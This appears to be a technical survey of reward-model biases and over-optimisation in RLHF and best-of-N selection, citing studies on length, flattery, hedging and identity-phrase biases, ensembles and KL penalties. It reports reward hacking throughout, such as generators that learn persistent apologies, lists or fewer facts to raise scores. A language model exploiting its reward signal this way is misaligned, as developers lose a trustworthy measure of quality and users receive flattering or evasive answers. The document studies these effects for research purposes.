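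A ranker's preference for a feature isn't an error if people share it. To check this, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, collected three human judgements on each of 100 matched pairs per feature. Their rankers disagreed with the majority human judgement on 39.4% of pairs, averaged over five features.

To fix this, they added training pairs in which the better response is preferred to a version of the worse one rewritten to have more of the unwanted feature. This lowered average disagreement to 32.5%. Nearly all of the improvement came from lower disagreement on vague answers (down 22.8 points) and unnecessary jargon (down 17.1 points).

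Mathematics is convenient for testing whether length biases a ranker, because one can pad a correct solution without making it wrong. Fein and colleagues paired wrong solutions with correct ones, which averaged 171 words when short and 477 when padded. An older encoder-based ranker did much better when the correct solution was padded. Several newer rankers did worse with padding, sometimes ranking a short wrong solution above a long correct one. Their developers had selected training data to reduce the bias toward long answers, and seem to have overcorrected.

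WorldPM relied less on length as it trained on more data, but a developer can also correct a finished ranker. Fein and colleagues subtract the average last vector of the short solutions from that of the padded ones and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction, p, which they remove from every vector:

new h = h − (p·h) × p

With a linear score head, the new score is w·h − (w·p)(p·h) + b. The developer can build the correction into w, so it adds no computation when the ranker is in use. The correction narrowed the gap between short and padded solutions, while average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. In a separate test with 64 answers per prompt, the average strength of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.10 to 0.04.

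*BiasReducer* (2026) tests the effect of length with real responses instead. It uses 1,000 pairs in which people preferred the shorter response, although the other was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. A ranker that always picked the shorter response would get a perfect score, so this test is useful only when combined with ordinary pairs.

Bharadwaj and colleagues compared prose answers with versions rewritten as lists. The rankers chose the lists about as often as people did, and disagreed with people on only 12.6% of pairs. Adding the extra training pairs made the rankers choose lists less often than people did and raised disagreement to 17.3%. Without the human judgements, the drop in list choices could easily have looked like a successful correction.

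A ranker may favour a flattering tone or agreement with a false statement, and these need separate tests. To test for agreement, Fein and colleagues added a wrong suggestion to the user's message on questions that a ranker could answer correctly. The four newer rankers then favoured the wrong answer on 24% to 58% of questions.

Removing a direction from the vector didn't solve this, because it also reduced agreement with users who were right. That is hard to avoid, since a ranker can't distinguish the two kinds of agreement without determining whether the user is right. Bharadwaj and colleagues' rankers already favored flattering tone less than people did, and the extra training pairs raised their disagreement with people from 40.6% to 44.4%.

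When Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of correct answers, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. All five rankers also preferred a confident wrong answer to a hedged one. Removing the direction for hedging reduced the penalty. The rankers then tended, as they should, to prefer hedging on questions they got wrong and direct answers on questions they got right.

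An irrelevant opening can have an even stronger effect. Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on votes from a Reddit forum for legal advice (*Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*). The ranker was right on 79% of held-out pairs. But when given each answer and a copy with only "I am a woman" added at the start, it chose the copy 98.8% of the time.

Adding the phrase only to the worse answer in each pair lowered accuracy by 18 points. This is a serious drop, but far smaller than one might expect from the 98.8% result. When two texts are otherwise identical, even a tiny bonus for the phrase decides the comparison, so a developer should also measure how often the phrase makes the ranker prefer a worse answer.

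Kumar and colleagues then trained on extra copies of each pair with random identity phrases added to the answers. This greatly reduced the phrases' effect on accuracy, with little loss of accuracy on the original pairs. It also helped, though less, with phrases not included in the training. Six base models had developed similar preferences on the Reddit data, so this bias seems to come mainly from the feedback, unlike the lean towards "love" or "freedom".

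**Ignoring the prompt.** To test whether a ranker uses the prompt, a developer can keep the response and remove or replace the prompt. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) had a ranker choose among 16 solutions to each math problem. It chose a correct solution 66.5% of the time when given the problem and 66.1% of the time without it.

The small effect of deleting the question is weak evidence that the ranker ignores it, because ranking added only two points to the 64.4% accuracy of a single unranked solution. Replacing the question with another one, or changing its numbers, altered the scores more than deleting it did, so the ranker does use the question, at least to detect contradictions. Deleting the question may matter so little because a written solution often repeats the important numbers.

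The prompt mattered much more in Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's test on general requests. With the real prompts, the correlation between a prompt's average score and its average human rating ranged from 0.40 to 0.58 across rankers. When they replaced every prompt with the same generic instruction, the correlation fell to between −0.03 and 0.15.

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, try to make rankers pay more attention to the prompt. They train a separate small model to reconstruct the prompt's vector from the response, and use its error, s, in the loss:

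loss = −log sigmoid(g + k × (s_better − s_worse))

where g is the score gap and k is a constant. If the better response also reflects the prompt more closely, the added term is negative and the pair has a stronger effect on training. If it reflects the prompt less closely, the pair has a weaker effect. For a 9-billion-parameter Gemma, RewardBench accuracy rose from 83.2% to 86.8%. The method needs an exception for safety, because a correct refusal can look off-topic.

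### When a remedy moves the problem

Correcting one shortcut can strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) subtracted a length penalty from a ranker's score and trained a small chat model on the adjusted score. The model's answers became shorter, as intended, but also sounded more confident and were less accurate on open factual questions. Training without the penalty had neither side effect.

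Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published remedies and found that none reported enough evidence to rule out this kind of substitution. They also prove that no test on a fixed set of responses can rule it out, because the new problem may appear only in responses that the corrected ranker favours. They recommend using the corrected ranker to select or train on responses from at least two models. The developer can then check whether those responses are correct and whether they have become more confident or more flattering.

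## Selecting and training other models with the score

A ranker can pass every test in the previous section and still fail in use, because those tests use responses that nobody selected for their high scores, whereas using a ranker means selecting high-scoring responses.

### Two ways to use a score

In best-of-N, a language model (the generator) writes N responses to a prompt, and the system returns the one with the highest score. The generator's weights don't change, so a developer can start using the method immediately, but every answer requires N generations. Coste, Anwar and colleagues needed about 700 hours of GPU time to generate and score 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023).

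Reinforcement learning changes the generator itself. The generator writes a response, the ranker scores it, and an algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusts the weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. After thousands of such steps, a single generation per prompt is enough. Developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the original generator:

reward = r − β × log(π(response | prompt) / π_start(response | prompt))

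If training has made a response 20 times as likely, the logarithm is 3.0, and with β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.3. The average of this logarithm over the new generator's responses is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measured in nats. It is the usual measure of how strongly a developer has optimized for a score.

For best-of-N, the divergence depends only on N. Let v be the share of the generator's possible responses that score lower than a given one. For a single random response, v is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of N, its probability density is N × v^(N−1), and averaging the logarithm of that density gives

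KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

For N = 16, the formula gives 2.773 − 0.938, or about 1.84 nats. For N = 1,000 it gives only 5.9, because the divergence grows with the logarithm of N. The derivation assumes that the generator almost never repeats itself. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that when it does repeat itself, the formula is an upper bound. For example, a generator that always gave the same answer would have a divergence of 0 for any N.

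### Why selection finds a ranker's errors

Suppose a score is the sum of a response's true quality and an independent error, both normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest-scoring of 16 responses will have an average score of 2.50, of which 1.25 is quality and 1.25 is error. With 1,000 responses, the average score rises to 4.58 and the average quality to 2.29. As the number of responses grows, the score overstates the selected response's quality by more, but that quality still improves.

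*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, OpenAI, 2022) proves that quality can't fall in this simple case, and attributes falls mainly to responses unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, a ranker may learn that longer is always better, and strong selection then favours answers far too long to be useful.

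Reinforcement learning can exploit a scoring error thoroughly because it trains the generator to repeat whatever scored well. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The generator began apologising persistently, and training collapsed.

### Quality rises and then falls

Measuring over-optimisation takes far more judgements than a developer can buy from people, so Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as a "gold" model in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used up to 90,000 of these pairs to train smaller rankers with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter generator against each ranker and used the gold model to score the results.

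The ranker's own score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fit the gain in gold score:

best-of-N: gain = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b depend on the ranker and the method. Roughly, a sets how fast quality improves at first, and b sets how quickly the ranker's errors offset that improvement. In best-of-N, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b), where it equals a²/(4b). With made-up values of a = 1 and b = 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5 (d² = 6.25 nats), which takes about 1,400 responses. Just 16 responses give a gain of 0.99. Halving b would double both the peak gain and the distance at which it occurs.

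The team chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000. This is stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit to the data used to choose it. The formula describes averages, though, and results for single prompts are erratic. For the prompt "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the ranker's highest-scoring answer out of 10 was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Its highest-scoring answer out of 100 was about a tornado. The ranker scored that answer much higher than "A sponge", but its gold score was −0.34.

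Larger rankers reached higher gold scores. In reinforcement learning, a was about the same for every ranker size while b shrank steadily, so larger rankers tolerated more optimisation. More feedback also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, rankers of every size performed close to chance. Repeating the data helped much less than collecting more. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons lowered the validation loss from 0.686 to 0.684, whereas one pass over 8,000 gave 0.655.

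Using a 6-billion-parameter generator hardly changed the amount of over-optimisation. Its responses were better at the start, so they had less room to improve, but the gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-N to achieve the same improvement, so a divergence budget in nats that suits one method is wrong for the other. Overoptimization also occurs without a separate ranker. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same rise and fall for methods such as DPO, using GPT-4's choices in place of the gold score. The reinforcement learning formula fits those results too.

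### How much optimisation the feedback can support

Gao and colleagues found no equally clean rule for the amount of feedback. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. For M comparisons and a divergence budget of K nats, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

The idea is that optimising a score resembles picking the best of many random draws with imperfect information about which is best. The highest of n draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ is about σ√(2 log n) above the average. A budget of K nats pays for choosing among roughly e^K responses, which gives a gain of at most σ√(2K). The feedback sets its own limit, because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and contain no information about any others. If a fraction p of those responses is relevant to a new prompt, then

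gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The smaller of the two quantities decides the result. With little feedback, extra divergence can't help, and with a small budget, extra feedback can't.

Aouad and colleagues also prove that a developer can come close to this upper bound. Comparing every pair among √(2M) responses takes about M comparisons and reveals their full order. The gain then depends on log(p√(2M)), which grows half as fast as log M. For large budgets, the gain is therefore within a factor of √2 of the upper bound. Random errors in the labels don't change the form of the law.

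To test it, the team added a score head to Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and trained them on labels from a 70-billion-parameter gold model. They varied M from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons per prompt. Each ranker then chose among up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, and the team recorded the highest average gold score the ranker reached at any N.

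A straight line in √(log M) fitted these peaks closely, with R² between 0.947 and 0.992 across model sizes, noisy and clean labels, and two optimisation methods. On the fitted curve, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to about 10,000 gives half of the improvement gained by increasing it from 600 to 300,000.

The evidence for the square root itself is weaker. For the smallest ranker, a line in log M fitted about as well. Its R² was 0.990 on clean labels, against 0.992 for the square root, and it fitted slightly better on noisy labels. Tests on the larger rankers with clean labels favoured the square root. The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M.

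According to the theory, the budget K should grow like log(pM). Ten times as much feedback justifies about 2.3 more nats, which in best-of-N means about ten times as many candidates. If the achievable gain is a better guide than the upper bound, the increase should be half that, about 1.15 nats. Nobody knows p in practice, so the rule is more useful for adjusting a budget than for setting one. A developer could use trusted judgements to find the best N for one dataset, then raise N as the dataset grows.

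Aouad and colleagues imitated the ideal result of reinforcement learning by giving more weight to high-scoring responses from an existing model, without training a generator. Actual training can produce responses that the original generator would almost never write, and a ranker is least reliable on those. The experiment also capped best-of-N at 8,192 responses, or about 8 nats, so it would have missed any peak beyond that.

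### Judges that reason and judges that only answer

In Malik and colleagues' tests, a ranker's accuracy on fixed pairs was a poor predictor of how well it worked in reinforcement learning. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found that for generative judges, higher accuracy can even go with worse reinforcement learning results.

The task was writing short stories. The gold judge was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, fine-tuned on 21,000 pairs of stories ordered by Reddit votes. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. Smaller judges, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, were trained on its labels in two versions. Answer-only judges learned to output the letter of the better story. Reasoning judges generated reasoning before the verdict and were trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for a correct verdict.

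Each judge then provided the preferences for training a writer. The writer produced two stories per prompt, the judge compared them in both orders, and a DPO update made the preferred story more likely. The pairs always came from the current writer, so they drifted away from the human stories the judges were trained on.

At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge on fixed pairs more often than the answer-only judges did. But writers trained with the answer-only judges reached higher peak ratings in seven of eight matched settings. The table gives their lead in Elo points, according to the gold judge.

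| Writer | Judge | Answer-only lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | +113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | +41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | +145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | +135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | +41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | +269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | +302 | 158 to 573 |

The average lead is 126 points, which corresponds to winning about 67% of comparisons. Five of the eight intervals exclude zero, but all eight reflect only the uncertainty in the recorded comparisons. Each setting had one training run, and another run could give a different lead.

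One run with a reasoning judge shows over-optimisation. Between steps 320 and 460, the writer's rating from its own judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501. Training a judge for longer could also make it less useful for training writers. A reasoning judge saved after 250 steps trained a better writer than the version saved after 300 steps, although it was less accurate on fixed pairs (79.2% against 82.3%).

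Making the judge larger than the writer still improved results. With a 4-billion-parameter writer and an answer-only judge, the average of the five best gold ratings was 1,467 when the judge had 4 billion parameters, 1,513 when it had 8 billion and 1,630 when it had 14 billion. Doubling the writer's size and keeping the 4-billion-parameter judge gave 1,645, barely more than the smaller writer with the 14-billion-parameter judge. Reasoning judges improved less regularly with size, and the 8-billion-parameter one gave slightly better results than the 14-billion-parameter one.

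The study does not establish that reasoning makes a judge worse, because the two kinds of judge differed in training objective as well as output, and it covers only creative writing. The gold judge is also an answer-only Qwen3 model, so it may share preferences with the answer-only judges it trained. When Raychev and colleagues had a different, much larger Qwen3 model compare 80 pairs of stories, it chose the answer-only writer's story in 42, no clear advantage.

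The stories also lacked variety despite their high gold ratings. When the writer and answer-only judge both had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the stories from the writer's best point began with the same line. A human reading several of them would probably have rated them lower than the gold judge did.

### Combining several rankers

If rankers make different errors, a response that fools one of them may not fool the others. Coste and colleagues trained five rankers on the same data with different random seeds and compared three ways of combining their scores:

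- the average
- the lowest score
- the average minus a constant times the variance

Suppose five rankers give response A scores of 3.0, 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, and all give response B 0.9. A wins on the average, 1.0 to 0.9, because of the single score of 3.0. B wins under the second rule because A's lowest score is 0.4. B also wins under the third with a constant of 0.5, by 0.9 to about 0.5.

This requires the scores to share a zero point, which the pairwise loss leaves arbitrary. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) solves this by adding a small term to the loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

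Coste and colleagues used rankers of 44 million parameters and a gold model of 7 billion. Their ensembles improved the final best-of-N gold score by about 30% over a single ranker, and by about 75% when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. With the wrong labels, using the plain average still led to over-optimisation, but using either of the two cautious rules did not.

Eisenstein and colleagues report less optimistic results. They used human preference data and T5 models, which have an encoder and a decoder, and pretrained five copies from scratch with different seeds. They tested the rankers on best-of-N selection of summaries, with a larger ranker comparing each chosen summary to the original model's. The larger ranker preferred the chosen summary in 85.3% of cases when a single ranker made the selection, 87.3% with five rankers that shared their pretraining, and 90% with five that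 were pretrained separately. Pretraining separate models is expensive, so most developers can afford only the shared-pretraining version, which gives the smaller gain.

Even pretraining the five rankers separately did not remove the errors they all shared. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about half of a chatbot's answers contained lists, compared with 8% of the answers in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length. A generator trained for factual accuracy learned to write short summaries with fewer numbers, which gave it fewer chances to make factual errors.

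Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give a formula for how much shared errors cost. If J judges have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, they are worth

J / (1 + (J − 1) × ρ)

independent judges. With a correlation of 0.5, five judges are worth 1.67, and no number of judges is worth more than 2. Afrin and Shihab also bound how far the winner's score can overstate its quality, by an amount proportional to the square root of the error variance times log N. Five such judges lower that bound by about 23% compared with one, and adding more can't lower it by more than 29%.

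Comparing the judges with each other doesn't reveal errors they all share. If they all overrate lists by the same amount, their scores are the same as if lists really were better. Detecting the error takes outside evidence, such as human judgements or a program that checks answers. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about training, that a growing ensemble with a shared bias leads the generator towards the biased average.

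### Limiting the divergence

The KL penalty keeps the generator close to responses the ranker can score reliably, but it doesn't correct the ranker. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score at a given divergence was the same with or without the penalty, which acted much like stopping training early. They caution that this may depend on their training settings.

That makes the strength of the penalty a trade-off. With a single ranker and noisy labels, Coste and colleagues needed a β of 0.2 to prevent over-optimisation in PPO, which lowered the gold score considerably. With an ensemble and either cautious rule, a β of 0.01 was enough and barely lowered the gold score.

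A strong limit can also prevent improvement when the score is good. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reports a small experiment with checkable answers in which raising β to 0.3 lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. Raychev and colleagues varied the corresponding constant in DPO, and the model trained with the weakest limit they tried reached the highest gold rating, peaking above 1,100, compared with under 400 for the strongest limit.

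*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that some recent large training runs use no KL penalty. In one of its examples, fixed rules determine the reward for reasoning instead of a learned score. Such rules have fewer errors for the model to exploit, so the example is weak support for dropping the penalty when the reward comes from a learned ranker.

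Penalizing large gradients or periodically resetting the reference model can also restrain training. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares both methods with the KL penalty. When the strength of each method was tuned, the gradient penalty usually gave the best results, with the clearest advantage for weak reward models. Resets did slightly better with the strongest reward model.

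### Refreshing the preference data

A developer can also collect new comparisons of the generator's current responses and retrain the ranker on them, so that those responses are no longer unfamiliar. Gao and colleagues' formula predicts the benefit. If k rounds each cover an equal part of the total distance d, the gold score rises by

b × d × log k

Going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four, so each further round adds less. The prediction assumes that a and b stay the same in every round. It also implies that new data reduces only the errors that b measures, but not the ordinary noise that slows improvement from the start.

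In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter generator, rankers of 70 and 160 million parameters and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. Each round added comparisons on 1,000 prompts. In the first round, the gold score fell below its starting level once the divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergence, though a little over-optimisation remained. Most methods gained little after the third round.

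Training the ranker on data from all rounds worked best, partly because there was more of it. But rankers trained only on the newest 1,000 prompts also did much better than the first-round ranker, which was also trained on 1,000 prompts, so fresh responses help even without more data.

Averaging the rankers from different rounds did no better than using the latest one, at least at the smaller size. The generator's starting point mattered more. Restarting each round from the original fine-tuned model was the most reliable. When the team instead continued training the previous round's generator, the generator over-optimised again in the second round, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth, even though the ranker had new data.
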